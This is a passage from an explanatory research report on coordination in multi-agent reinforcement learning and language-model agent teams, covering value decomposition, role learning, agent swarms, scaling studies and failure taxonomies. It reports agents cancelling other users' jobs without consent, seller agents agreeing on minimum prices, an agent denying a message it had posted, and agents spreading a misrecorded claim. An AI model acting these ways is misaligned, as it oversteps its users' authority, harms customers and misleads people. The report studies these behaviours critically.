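This arrangement does not by itself solve the climbing game. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared a critic with access to everything with critics that each have access to only one agent's history. The central critic can learn the whole payoff table, including the payoff of 11. But A's policy update still averages over B's actions, and the averages are the same as before.

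Lyu and colleagues prove that if the critics are accurate, both kinds give the same update on average. The central critic's updates vary at least as much as the other kind's from one sample to the next. In their tests, agents trained with either kind of critic settled on a3 and b3, which give a reward of 5, while a single controller choosing both actions always found the pair that gives 11.

### Splitting the team's value among agents

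Another approach learns a value for each agent that adds up to the team's value. Sunehag and colleagues use

Q_team = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + ... + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ),

where hᵢ is what agent i has observed and done so far. No agent gets a reward of its own. Training adjusts all the individual values until their sum predicts the team's reward. Each agent can then pick the action with its own highest value, and these choices together maximise the sum.

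A sum can't represent every payoff, as the temperature example at the start of the report showed. It also fails on this simpler table, because 0 + 8 does not equal 1 + 1:

| | B chooses 1 | B chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A chooses 2 | 1 | 8 |

The closest sum values the best joint action at 6.5 instead of 8. That error matters if the agents have an alternative worth between 6.5 and 8. In one test by Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, an agent first chose between this game and one that always gave a reward of 7. With value decomposition, the team chose the game that gave 7.

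Their own method, QMIX, earned the 8. It replaces the sum with a more flexible function:

Q_team = f(Q₁, ..., Qₙ), with ∂Q_team/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

The team's value must never fall when an agent's individual value rises. Agents can then still choose separately, because the team's value is highest when each agent picks the action it values most. In practice f, the function that combines the individual values into the team's value, is a small neural network with no negative weights. It can change with the state of the game, and developers can discard it after training.

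QMIX can't represent payoffs in which an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same moment. The choice of temperature units is such a case, since the sender should use Celsius only if the receiver expects it. QMIX's closest approximation assigns a value of 1 to one matching pair and 1/3 to each of the other three combinations. These values are inaccurate but good enough, because they lead both agents to choose the same unit.

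QMIX can go wrong when near misses are costly:

| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 8 | −30 | −30 |
| a2 | −30 | 0 | 0 |
| a3 | −30 | 0 | 0 |

Here a1 is A's best action when B chooses b1 and its worst when B chooses b2 or b3, but QMIX has to rank A's actions the same way in every column. It can rank a1 and b1 highest, estimate the 8 correctly and estimate −15 for the other eight cells, for a total squared error of 1,800. Or it can rank them lowest, estimate the four zeros correctly and estimate −22.4 for the other five cells, for an error of about 1,155. QMIX minimizes this error, so it ranks a1 and b1 lowest, and the agents get 0 instead of 8.

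Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted QMIX*, use this table with penalties of −12 and conclude that QMIX fails there too, even when given all the payoffs. But a hand calculation shows that estimating 8 for the best cell and −6 for the rest satisfies the condition and gives a smaller error than their published solution, so QMIX fails only with a somewhat larger penalty.

In theory, their remedy works for any payoffs. It counts errors on most joint actions at only a fraction α of their full weight. In the table above, α = 0.1 is small enough that the better fit keeps the 8. To estimate which joint actions should get full weight, the software trains a second, unrestricted estimate alongside QMIX.

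*MAVEN* (2019) proves that for some payoffs, exploring more within a fixed training time makes QMIX less likely to learn the best action.

### Learning roles

Developers often train one network for all the agents, so that each agent can learn from the others' experience. But agents with the same network behave alike when they observe the same things. Sunehag and colleagues give each agent an identifier as an input, so the network can learn a different behaviour for each one. These identifiers work like the Leader and Follower labels, except that nobody has to write a rule for what each one means.

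Wang, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *ROMA*, let roles change during a task. At each step:

1. A network reads an agent's current observation and produces a probability distribution over possible roles.
2. The software draws a role from it, in the form of a short list of numbers.
3. Another network turns those numbers into the settings of the agent's own policy.

Agents with similar roles therefore behave similarly and share what they learn. Training minimises three terms:

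L = L_TD + λ_I L_I + λ_D L_D

L_TD is the usual error in predicting the team's reward. L_I penalises roles that don't fit the agent's past behaviour, which stops roles from changing erratically. L_D pushes each pair of agents towards either having similar roles or behaving differently. The two λs set the weights of L_I and L_D.

In one StarCraft battle, the roles of ROMA's agents at first depended on their positions, which helped them form an arc around the enemy. By step 8 the roles depended on health, and the healthiest unit moved forward to draw fire away from injured ones. By step 19 they depended on both position and health. ROMA's agents can learn from the reward when to change roles, whereas the robots in DynaHMRC got in each other's way partly because nothing specified when a responsibility ended. But ROMA's roles are lists of numbers, so people have to infer their meaning from the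 agents' behavior.

*RODE* (2020) groups actions that have similar effects and limits each role to one group, so an agent has fewer actions to explore at any moment. Agents choose a new role every few steps.

### Actions that take different amounts of time

The standard decision model assumes that all agents choose an action at every step. This is awkward if one robot needs 12 steps to fetch a tool and another needs 5 to carry a box. Researchers extended the model with macro-actions, such as "fetch the tool", that each run until their own stopping condition is met. In *Asynchronous Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), each agent gets a new observation and chooses its next macro-action when its current one ends, even if the others are still busy.

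The learning rule then has to count everything that happened in between. If a macro-action starts at step t and lasts k steps, its reward is

r_t + γr_{t+1} + ... + γᵏ⁻¹r_{t+k−1},

where γ is a number of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The robot that fetches the tool makes one decision instead of 12, so random exploration tries out whole errands and not just aimless steps. Xiao, Hoffman and Amato (2020), in *Macro-Action-Based Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted deep Q-learning to this setting and found that it had an advantage over learning with single steps.

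Agents can learn timing this way, because "wait at the bench until a teammate arrives" can be a macro-action too. But they can use only the macro-actions they have, and *Asynchronous Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Limited Communication* (2025) notes that a leading method assumes these are defined in advance. A robot partway through a long macro-action may also be slow to react to its teammates if the action's stopping condition ignores what they do.

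### Why trained teams fail with strangers

Suppose two teams train separately on the temperature task. One settles on Celsius and the other on Fahrenheit, and both get a perfect score. If the sender from one team then works with the receiver from the other, they fail every time.

Real tasks can involve many arbitrary choices. With ten choices, each between two equally good options, agents from two separately trained teams agree on all of them only about once in a thousand times. Working with a new partner without any practice together is called zero-shot coordination. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) note in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that policies from separate training runs are often incompatible, while people who reason independently can often find compatible ones.

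*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) changes what the agents train for. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the expected reward when two agents use the policies π₁ and π₂. Ordinary self-play, in which the agents always train with each other, maximises J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play maximises

E_φ[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where φ is a randomly chosen relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two identical objects, and E_φ is the average over these relabellings. An agent can't profit from a convention that depends on arbitrary labels, because its partner's labels keep changing.

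For example, two drones get a reward only if they land on the same pad out of ten. Nine pads look alike and give a reward of 1, and the tenth has a different colour and gives 0.9. In self-play, the drones settle on one of the nine and get 1, but either drone would match a drone from another team only one time in nine. In Other-Play, aiming for one of the nine gets about 0.11 on average, because the relabelling shuffles those pads. Both drones therefore learn to use the coloured pad, and so will any other drone trained this way.

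The main test of Other-Play was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints. The card colours are interchangeable, so a team can invent a private code based on them. In 2020, Other-Play produced agents that could play with unfamiliar AI partners and with people. General-purpose coding agents have since matched specialised methods in some games, but specialised methods still led on most Hanabi measures in 2026.

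Other-Play requires somebody to specify the symmetries, which is easy for card colours and much harder for most real tasks. It can also leave ties. Suppose one unusual pad always gives a reward of 0.9 and another gives 1.8 half the time. Both average 0.9 and no relabelling turns one into the other, so separate teams may still choose differently.

Treutlein and colleagues add a tie-breaking rule and prove that the result is optimal for the problem as they define it. But the rule is an arbitrary convention that everyone must share in advance. They conclude that their definition doesn't capture what zero-shot coordination is supposed to achieve.

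### Training language models to lead a team

Researchers have also begun to use reinforcement learning to train language models for teamwork. SyncPlan's coordinator, for example, learned partly from rewards in the game it was directing. The most detailed account from a commercial developer is *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Moonshot AI on its model. The model can act as a lead agent that creates sub-agents while it works, gives them tasks to do in parallel and combines their results. *SwarmBench* (2026) calls this arrangement an agent swarm.

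Only the lead agent learns. The sub-agents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and the training treats their results as part of the environment. This avoids both problems from the start of this section, because the lead's teammates don't change as it learns and only one agent needs credit. Moonshot's researchers chose this design because a right or wrong final answer doesn't show how well each sub-agent did.

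The lead agent's reward has three parts:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

- **r_perf** measures how well the team solved the whole task.
- **r_parallel** rewards the lead for creating sub-agents. Without it, the lead can fall into the habit of doing everything itself.
- **r_finish** rewards sub-agents for completing their tasks. Without it, the lead can collect r_parallel by starting lots of pointless ones.

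The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, so in the end only the result counts.

Training also limits the number of critical steps, which measures how long the work takes when sub-agents run in parallel. The count for each stage is the lead's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. If the lead takes one step to start three sub-agents that need 10, 12 and 40 steps, the stage has 41 critical steps. Splitting the longest job in half between two sub-agents reduces this to 21, while splitting the 10-step job leaves it at 41. The lead therefore benefits from dividing work evenly, not from starting as many sub-agents as possible.

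The training tasks included searches across many sources and other jobs too long for one agent to finish within its limits. The prompts didn't tell the model to work in parallel, but it did so more and more as training continued, and its accuracy rose too. The final scores were:

| Test | One agent | Agent swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (difficult web research) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
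| Moonshot's own swarm tests | 41.6% | 58.3% |

On BrowseComp, a single agent that also managed its limited memory scored 74.9%, which reduces the swarm's advantage to 3.5 points. Much of the swarm's benefit may come from giving each sub-agent a short, separate record to work with. The large gain on Moonshot's own tests is unsurprising because Moonshot designed them to reward parallel work. These comparisons also don't separate the effect of training from the effect of having more agents, which would require testing an untrained lead with the same sub-agents.

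The gain in speed is clearer. On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than one agent, with the biggest savings at the highest scores. Kimi's website reports that the swarm cut running time by 80% in internal tests. Both figures measure elapsed time, and total computation can still rise when many sub-agents run at once.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a May 2026 survey, found no other industrial system in its collection that openly described training its lead agent this way. It also notes that the next version, K2.6, can use up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps, up from 100 and 1,500 in K2.5. These limits don't measure how well the agents coordinate.

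Because the sub-agents are kept fixed, they also never learn to coordinate with one another. This suits research tasks, where each sub-agent can search different sources and report back. If one sub-agent had to write the temperature sender and another the receiver, the lead would still have to notice that the units must match and choose a unit for both.

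## What happens as teams grow

A team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling a large team roughly quadruples that number. Moonshot's K2.6 can direct up to 300 sub-agents, which would form 44,850 pairs if each had to talk to all the others.

Work that has to happen in sequence also limits what a bigger team can gain. Suppose a job would take one agent 100 hours. Ten of those hours go to steps that must be done one after another, and any number of agents can share the other 90. Even if communication took no time, no team could finish in under 10 hours. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

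Now suppose each agent also has to spend half an hour with every other agent to keep their parts consistent. A team of n agents then needs

T(n) = 10 + 90/n + 0.5(n − 1) hours.

| Agents | Pairs | Hours to finish | Total hours of work by all agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 10 | 30 | 110 |
| 10 | 45 | 23.5 | 145 |
| 20 | 190 | 24 | 290 |
| 40 | 780 | 31.75 | 880 |

The fastest team has 13 agents and takes about 22.9 hours. Forty agents take longer than five and do eight times as much work.

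A lead agent reduces the number of connections to one per worker. But if reading each worker's report takes half an hour, a lead with 39 workers spends 19.5 hours reading, which is as long as each agent in the team of 40 spent talking. The workers can do other things in the meantime, but anything that depends on the lead has to wait.

### Finance gains, crafting loses

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured these costs and benefits on real tasks. The researchers, from Google and MIT, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

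- **Independent:** agents work alone, and the software joins their outputs without checking them.
- **Centralised:** a lead agent directs the others, who can't message each other.
- **Decentralised:** peers debate over several rounds.
- **Hybrid:** a lead agent directs the work, and the others can also message each other.

All five arrangements had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget, so each agent in a team had less to spend than an agent working alone. The table shows how the average score of two kinds of team differed from the single agent's, in relative terms:

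| Test | Single agent's score | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

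Decentralised teams did best on web research (+9%) and office tasks (+6%). Over all tests and kinds of team, the average change was −0.3%.

In the financial tasks, one agent could read news about regulation while another read company filings and a third studied operations. The lead then combined what they found. A single agent had to work through the same sources one at a time and covered less material.

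To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent and the inventory to another, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent, which did the crafting, was needed. The team's messages used up budget that the agents could have used for reasoning.

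### What predicts a gain or a loss

How well a task splits into separate parts is probably the best guide. Kim and colleagues rated the complexity of each test from 0 to 1, and finance (0.41) and crafting (0.42) scored almost the same but had opposite results. But the statistical model doesn't directly measure how well a task splits, so this explanation comes from reading the runs afterwards.

They put more weight on how well a single agent already does, and conclude that extra agents tend to make things worse once it succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Two results were exceptions. Decentralised teams did better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent scored 63%, and centralised teams did worse on command-line tasks, where it scored 34%.

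The statistical support for this threshold is also weaker than it looks. The threshold claim depends on extra agents helping less as the single agent's score rises, but that effect did not hold under the strictest check, which accounts for all the data coming from just six tests. The result that did hold shows only that scores are higher on tasks where a single agent does well, as expected.

Teams also seemed less suited to tasks with many tools, but this depends on which tests are included. An earlier version of *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) covered 180 configurations on four tests. In that version, communication overhead hurt performance significantly more when a task had many tools. The effect was no longer significant after the researchers added software repair and command-line tasks.

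The full predictive model identified the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice. But those configurations came from the same six tests used to fit the model, and it predicted scores poorly on a test left out entirely. The detailed measures of coordination added little. The full model explained 37.3% of the variation in held-out scores, compared with 36.0% for a simple model based on the AI model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents.

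The study reports that independent teams "amplify" errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra computation that coordination failures cause, not how much more often teams fail. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as the single agent, which already failed about half of them, so a 17-fold increase would have been impossible.

The study by Kim and colleagues provides less evidence about team size than its title suggests. A single agent took 7.2 turns of reasoning on average, a decentralised team 26.1, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to the averages for different kinds of team, and on that curve doubling the team more than triples the turns. They concluded that beyond three or four agents, each one has too little budget left to reason well, but the curve mixes the effect of size with the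 effect of structure. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven.

A fixed budget also puts large teams at a disadvantage. More computation may improve results, as Park and colleagues found on unfamiliar puzzles. But a team with more resources may do better just because it reads more. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov stress that many comparisons can't separate better coordination from better access to information. They kept the model, tools and prompts the same across five arrangements and tested them on 100 prediction-market questions. No difference between any two arrangements remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

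The two tests added later used only 20 tasks each, so a single score on either can easily be off by 20 percentage points. The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. If newer models succeed alone on most of these tasks, a team has less to add.

### 45 agents looking for bugs

In August 2026 Anthropic published two experiments with larger teams and newer models. In the first, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security vulnerabilities. The agents all had the same prompt and shared a forum, but each had its own virtual machine. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each finding was new and valid.

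The comparison group used the standard method, in which independent agents each search an assigned part of the code. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the results were:

| | Vulnerabilities | Tokens | Vulnerabilities per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team of 45 with a forum | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |

A token is a short piece of text, and the number of tokens is a rough measure of the computing used. Within each project's core directories, the team and the independent agents used about the same number of tokens per find. The team looks three times as efficient overall, but it could search anywhere, while the independent agents had to stay in those directories. About half of the team's finds came from outside them.

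Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared on both lists, so the team missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. Running both methods would find more than either alone.

The team kept finding vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate, and its agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of bug. Anthropic predicts that this sort of coordination will eventually beat uncoordinated search. The experiment can't show that it already does, because it had no comparison group of 45 agents that were equally free to explore but had no forum.

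Finding bugs is also an easy case for a team. Each bug counts separately, so the team's total is close to the sum of the agents' individual scores, and one agent's mistake doesn't spoil another's work. The agents mainly have to avoid searching the same places.

### 80 agents building one game

The second experiment required much more coordination. Teams of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play on the web. They again had their own machines and a forum, plus a shared code repository.

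Anthropic measured the share of proposed changes that ended up in the main version of the game, and how much the agents worked on the same files. An agent's overlap score is the average fraction of its files that others wrote, with more weight on files where the agent wrote more. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. An agent that shares no files scores 0.

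The models behaved very differently:

- **Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6** worked on the same files but merged few of their changes. Teams of 80 proposed 876 and 980 changes, and many conflicted with each other, after which the agents abandoned them. The merged share fell steeply as teams grew.
- **Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview** merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files.
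- **Sonnet 5** merged most of its changes while also sharing files.

Anthropic advises people who run teams in Claude Code to have agents work on separate files, so doing this isn't necessarily a failure. But a game has many parts that need to fit together, and if agents never touch each other's code, it may be nobody's job to connect those parts.

All the games were bad, with unplayable speeds and nearly incomprehensible interfaces. A high merge rate therefore shows that agents avoided or resolved conflicts, but it doesn't show that what they built was good.

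Some teams had prescribed roles, such as core programming, artistic direction or play testing. In others, one agent was CEO and the rest had to take assignments from it. Neither arrangement made much difference. This is weak evidence against roles and leaders in general, because if every game is bad, it is hard to detect the benefit of a better structure.

### A year in the AI Village

Twelve hours is too short to show what happens when agents build up a shared history. The AI Village, a project of the research group AI Digest, has run for over a year. It began with four agents working two hours a day and now has 27 working eight hours a day. Each agent has a computer and a memory file, and they communicate by group chat, email and shared documents.

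Procedures in the Village tend to grow faster than results. Kozobarich describes one example in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, in which the agents planned a scavenger hunt for people. Within five minutes, the plan included time capsules buried around the world, environmental sensors, activities across 24 time zones and an analytics dashboard. Each addition made sense given the one before, but the project collapsed.

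Written records should save a growing team a lot of talking, since an agent can write something down once instead of telling 26 others. The Village agents write plenty of guides and lists of lessons, but they don't point new agents to them and often rediscover the same lessons later.

Errors can also spread through these records. A charity politely rejected a tool the agents had built to check who qualifies for benefits. The agents recorded its reply as a sign of interest. By the end of the campaign, they were telling others that the charity used the tool to check more than 100 million people.

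Agents can go along with the group despite good evidence against its view. In a game with secret saboteurs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally announced in the chat that it was one, then denied having said so. Another agent posted the timestamped logs. Some agents still couldn't find the message, and the agent that had first noticed it apologised for spreading unverified information.

Nobody can tell from the Village how much of this comes from the number of agents, because the models, working hours and goals also changed. Better models clearly helped with some problems. According to AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, OpenAI's o3 regularly abandoned its goals to work on spreadsheets, while GPT-5.2 did not. Yet when the Village repeated its 2025 fundraiser a year later, more capable agents raised less money. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* attributes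 this partly to the absence of people in the chat, who had helped the first time, and partly to the fading novelty of an AI-run fundraiser.

### Fourteen kinds of failure

A more systematic way to study failures is to collect many records of agents at work, called traces, and classify what went wrong. The best-known classification is MAST, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025). Six experts read 150 traces, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, from five software frameworks for agent teams, and developed the categories as they read. Three people then labelled samples independently and refined the definitions until their agreement score reached 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

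OpenAI's o1 model used these definitions to label 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. In a check against human labels, it found 77% of the failures that people had marked, and 83% of its own labels were correct. The shares of all recorded failures were:

| Group | Failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Not following the task's requirements | 11.8% |
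| | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Not keeping to a role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents | Acting against one's own reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholding information | 0.85% |
| Checking the result | Checking incorrectly | 9.1% |
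| | Checking too little or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stopping too early | 6.2% |

An agent working alone can also fail in many of these ways, such as by repeating steps, ignoring requirements or acting against its own reasoning. The failures that most clearly require a second agent, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, make up less than 3% of the total. MAST has no traces of single agents on the same tasks, so it can't show how many of the failures come from teamwork.

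The models are old: GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeLlama-7B. The categories may still be useful, but the percentages probably don't apply to current systems.

Another often-quoted result from this work is that agent teams failed between 41% and 86.7% of the time on benchmark tasks, such as writing small games or answering mathematics questions. The frameworks didn't all run on the same benchmark, so their rates aren't directly comparable. The rates also don't measure how often teams fail in real use, although Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, for example, write that such systems fail "in production" at these rates.

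There is still little research to compare with MAST. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on the failures of language-model agents and found only two that focus mainly on coordination.

### Debates that end in the wrong answer

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower kind of teamwork, in which groups of usually three, five or seven agents worked on the same question, such as a medical or financial problem. The agents ran on open models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B. In most tasks they first answered alone, then read each other's answers and revised their own for up to five rounds. The researchers classified 3,211 of these debates that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer.

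They report that 94.9% of these debates involved a failure to recover from an error. This is close to true by definition, because a group that discusses a question for several rounds and still gets it wrong has failed to recover. The more specific categories are more informative. In 62% of failed debates, agents kept a wrong view of the problem after a correction, and in 60% they agreed too early. A debate can have several labels, so these figures don't add up to 100% and aren't comparable with MAST's shares.

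Another category, failures of the moderator or hierarchy, appeared in 43%. It includes groups that kept changing direction (27%), moderators that didn't ask the right questions or insist on checks (11%), and moderators that chose the wrong final answer (7%). MAST has no category for weak moderators, although its group of failures in checking results partly overlaps with this one.

The researchers also labelled 500 debates that ended in the right answer, and 91% of these contained at least one error. The table compares them with failed debates on the same kinds of question:

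| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Poor use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Moderator or hierarchy failure | 12% | 43% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong view after a correction | 8% | 60% |

Successful groups reasoned badly about as often as failed ones, but were better at correcting themselves. The size of this difference is uncertain because the model that labelled the failed debates was told they had failed, while the one that labelled the successful debates wasn't told the outcome. A model that has been told a debate failed is more likely to label an agreement as premature.

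Larger groups didn't fail significantly less often, and they made it harder for a minority with the right answer to prevail. The group overrode a correct minority and ended up wrong in 11.4% of debates with three agents, rising to 17.7% with seven. A correct minority prevailed over a wrong majority in 7.9% of debates with three agents, but only 2.5% with seven.

### Reading causes from traces

A trace shows what the agents wrote and did, but not what would have happened if one of them had acted differently. The same behaviour can also have several causes. If an agent lacks a fact it needs, a teammate may have withheld the fact, or the agent may have received it and then ignored or lost it. Cemri and colleagues define these cases separately, but acknowledge that an automatic labeller can confuse failures with similar symptoms.

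The debates show how labels can suggest the wrong remedy, in this case stronger supervision. The many moderator failures labeled "weak oversight" may simply reflect the rules, since the moderator in the standard debates wasn't allowed to intervene and only picked an answer if the agents hadn't agreed. When Pitre and colleagues compared these debates with ones where a supervisor could ask questions and give guidance, the supervised groups switched answers less often but failed about as much.

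When the researchers let agents retrieve relevant documents on two sets of questions, the failure rate fell from 74.6% to 36.4%, the largest effect of any change they tested. Comparing successful and failed debates would not have shown that evidence mattered this much, because poor use of it was equally common in both.

Changing one thing and rerunning the same tasks is therefore much better evidence of a cause than a label. Cemri and colleagues did this with ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company. In some traces, an agent had ended a conversation without the CEO agent's consent. Giving the CEO agent the final say raised the success rate by 9.4%. Adding a check that the finished program did what the user had asked raised it by 15.6%. Many tasks still failed after both changes, so the researchers had found some of the causes from the traces, but not all.

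## When agents serve different people

The agents on a coding or research team usually work for one person, or at least towards one result. But agents working for different people also interact. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) points out that several people's agents can already add food to a single DoorDash order. Different programmers' agents also often share a codebase.

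This changes the problem. A team had one reward, R(x₁, ..., xₙ), and every agent tried to raise it. Now each user i has a separate result, uᵢ(x₁, ..., xₙ), which depends on what all the agents do, and each agent tries to raise only its own user's result. Before anyone can call one outcome better for the group, somebody has to decide how much each user's result counts, for example by choosing the weights in

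W = w₁u₁ + ... + wₙuₙ.

No agent is responsible for W, and the agents may not even know the weights.

Whether coordination is good also depends on whose interests are counted, since sellers can coordinate at their customers' expense. In one of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

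### Four users and one budget

In one scenario from *Worse Together*, four users have jobs waiting to run overnight on a shared computer system. The jobs need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million:

| User | Jobs | Tokens needed | What the user tells the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 40 tests | 72 million | A launch decision on Monday depends on them |
| Viktor | 10 experiments | 54 million | They are for a paper, and the later ones add less |
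| Omar | 40 routine checks | 72 million | Drop as many as necessary |
| Rosa | One job in two stages | 90 million | Friday would be fine |

All the jobs start automatically and take about 15 hours. By a hand calculation, running them all uses up the budget in a little over five hours, when about a third of each user's work is done and probably no job is complete. An agent can reasonably leave its own user's jobs running, but if all four agents do, every user may end up with nothing.

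A better plan would use 99 million tokens to run all of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's, and cancel the rest. Omar and Rosa could both accept this, but each has told only their own agent.

Paliskara and colleagues built 77 scenarios with this kind of conflict, in four environments:

- In 25 scenarios, 4 to 16 users share a computing budget.
- In 3 scenarios, four users want their code changes tested and merged before a release, but there are too few test machines for all of them.
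- In 24 scenarios, patients need urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic.
- In 25 scenarios, 4 to 16 people share a food order, a restaurant reservation or a trip.

The study compared one agent serving all the users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Only some of the teams could exchange messages. The five models were Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (sol and terra) and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max. Not every model ran in every environment.

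With the shared computing budget, the score was the value of the completed jobs as a percentage of the best possible plan. Agents didn't know these values and had to infer priorities from what the users told them. The average scores of the two Claude models were:

| Model | One agent for everyone | Team with messages | Team without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

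The single agent beat the team with messages in 102 of 122 comparisons, counting each scenario once for each of the five models. Because the experimenters chose the value of each job, they also rescored the episodes with other values in the same order of priority, and the count hardly changed. The result therefore depends on whose work should come first, but not much on the exact values.

### Agents that never act

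In larger teams, a smaller share of the agents ever acted. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% to 10%, so the number acting fell from between two and three to between one and two. For GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%, so three or four agents acted whatever the team size.

Jobs here start by themselves, so when an agent does nothing, its user's jobs still use the shared budget. In the number-guessing games, by contrast, groups did better when some members kept the same guess.

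Paliskara and colleagues found that larger teams scored lower, and that the lower scores were correlated with less participation, later first actions and, above all, more tokens spent on jobs that never finished. These are only correlations, and the larger teams also faced different scenarios, so the study can't show how much of the decline comes from team size alone.

### Cancelling other people's jobs

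The software let any agent cancel any job and recorded who had done it. In teams with messaging, the GPT and Qwen agents cancelled other users' jobs without the owner's consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, depending on the model. Sonnet 5 agents did so an average of 0.59 times per episode, and Opus 5 agents never did.

These figures leave out cases in which an agent cancelled a job before telling the owner, so agents may have acted without prior agreement more often than reported. Another language model judged whether the owner had consented, and nobody checked its judgements against human ones.

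Episodes with this kind of interference usually had higher scores than other episodes of the same scenario. This makes sense because the budget can't cover everything, and stopping a low-priority job leaves more for the important ones. But the score counts only completed work, with no penalty for taking a decision away from the person whose job it was, and the agent that cancels a job may be wrong about how much it matters. A user who lost a night's work would have good reason to complain even if the group gained overall.

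The score also doesn't measure fairness, so Opus 5 teams got no credit for spreading their results more evenly among the users than Sonnet 5 and GPT teams did.

### A lead that ranks the work

A lead agent could make these choices openly. Paliskara and colleagues added one to the Claude teams that shared a computing budget. The lead had no jobs of its own, and each user still had their own agent. In one version, only the lead could change jobs. In the other, it could only advise, but the users told their agents to follow its decisions. In both versions, the lead had instructions to use the budget where it did the most good per token and not to aim for equal shares.

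Teams with a lead did better than teams without one at every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the lead also had instructions to rank jobs strictly by their value relative to the resources they used, the teams beat the single agent with four and eight users, but not with sixteen. The advisory lead also helped, so a lead can be useful without sole control over the jobs.

The comparison with the single agent is not quite fair, because the single agent's instructions ended with "Do your best for everyone." It might have scored higher if it had been told to rank the jobs by value. In most of the conditions with a lead, the experimenters also had to discard more than half of Sonnet 5's four-user episodes because of technical errors.

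The code-merging scenarios show that a lead without clear priorities can make things worse. In the hardest of the three, one machine is available for 105 minutes, but the four users' changes need 130 minutes of testing. The best plan leaves out the least important change. Release value, as a percentage of the best plan, was:

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 79% | 79% |
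| Team with messages | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead but no extra guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team told the release manager's order of priority | 97% | 67% |
| Team told the order, and that the last change must drop out | 83% | 95% |
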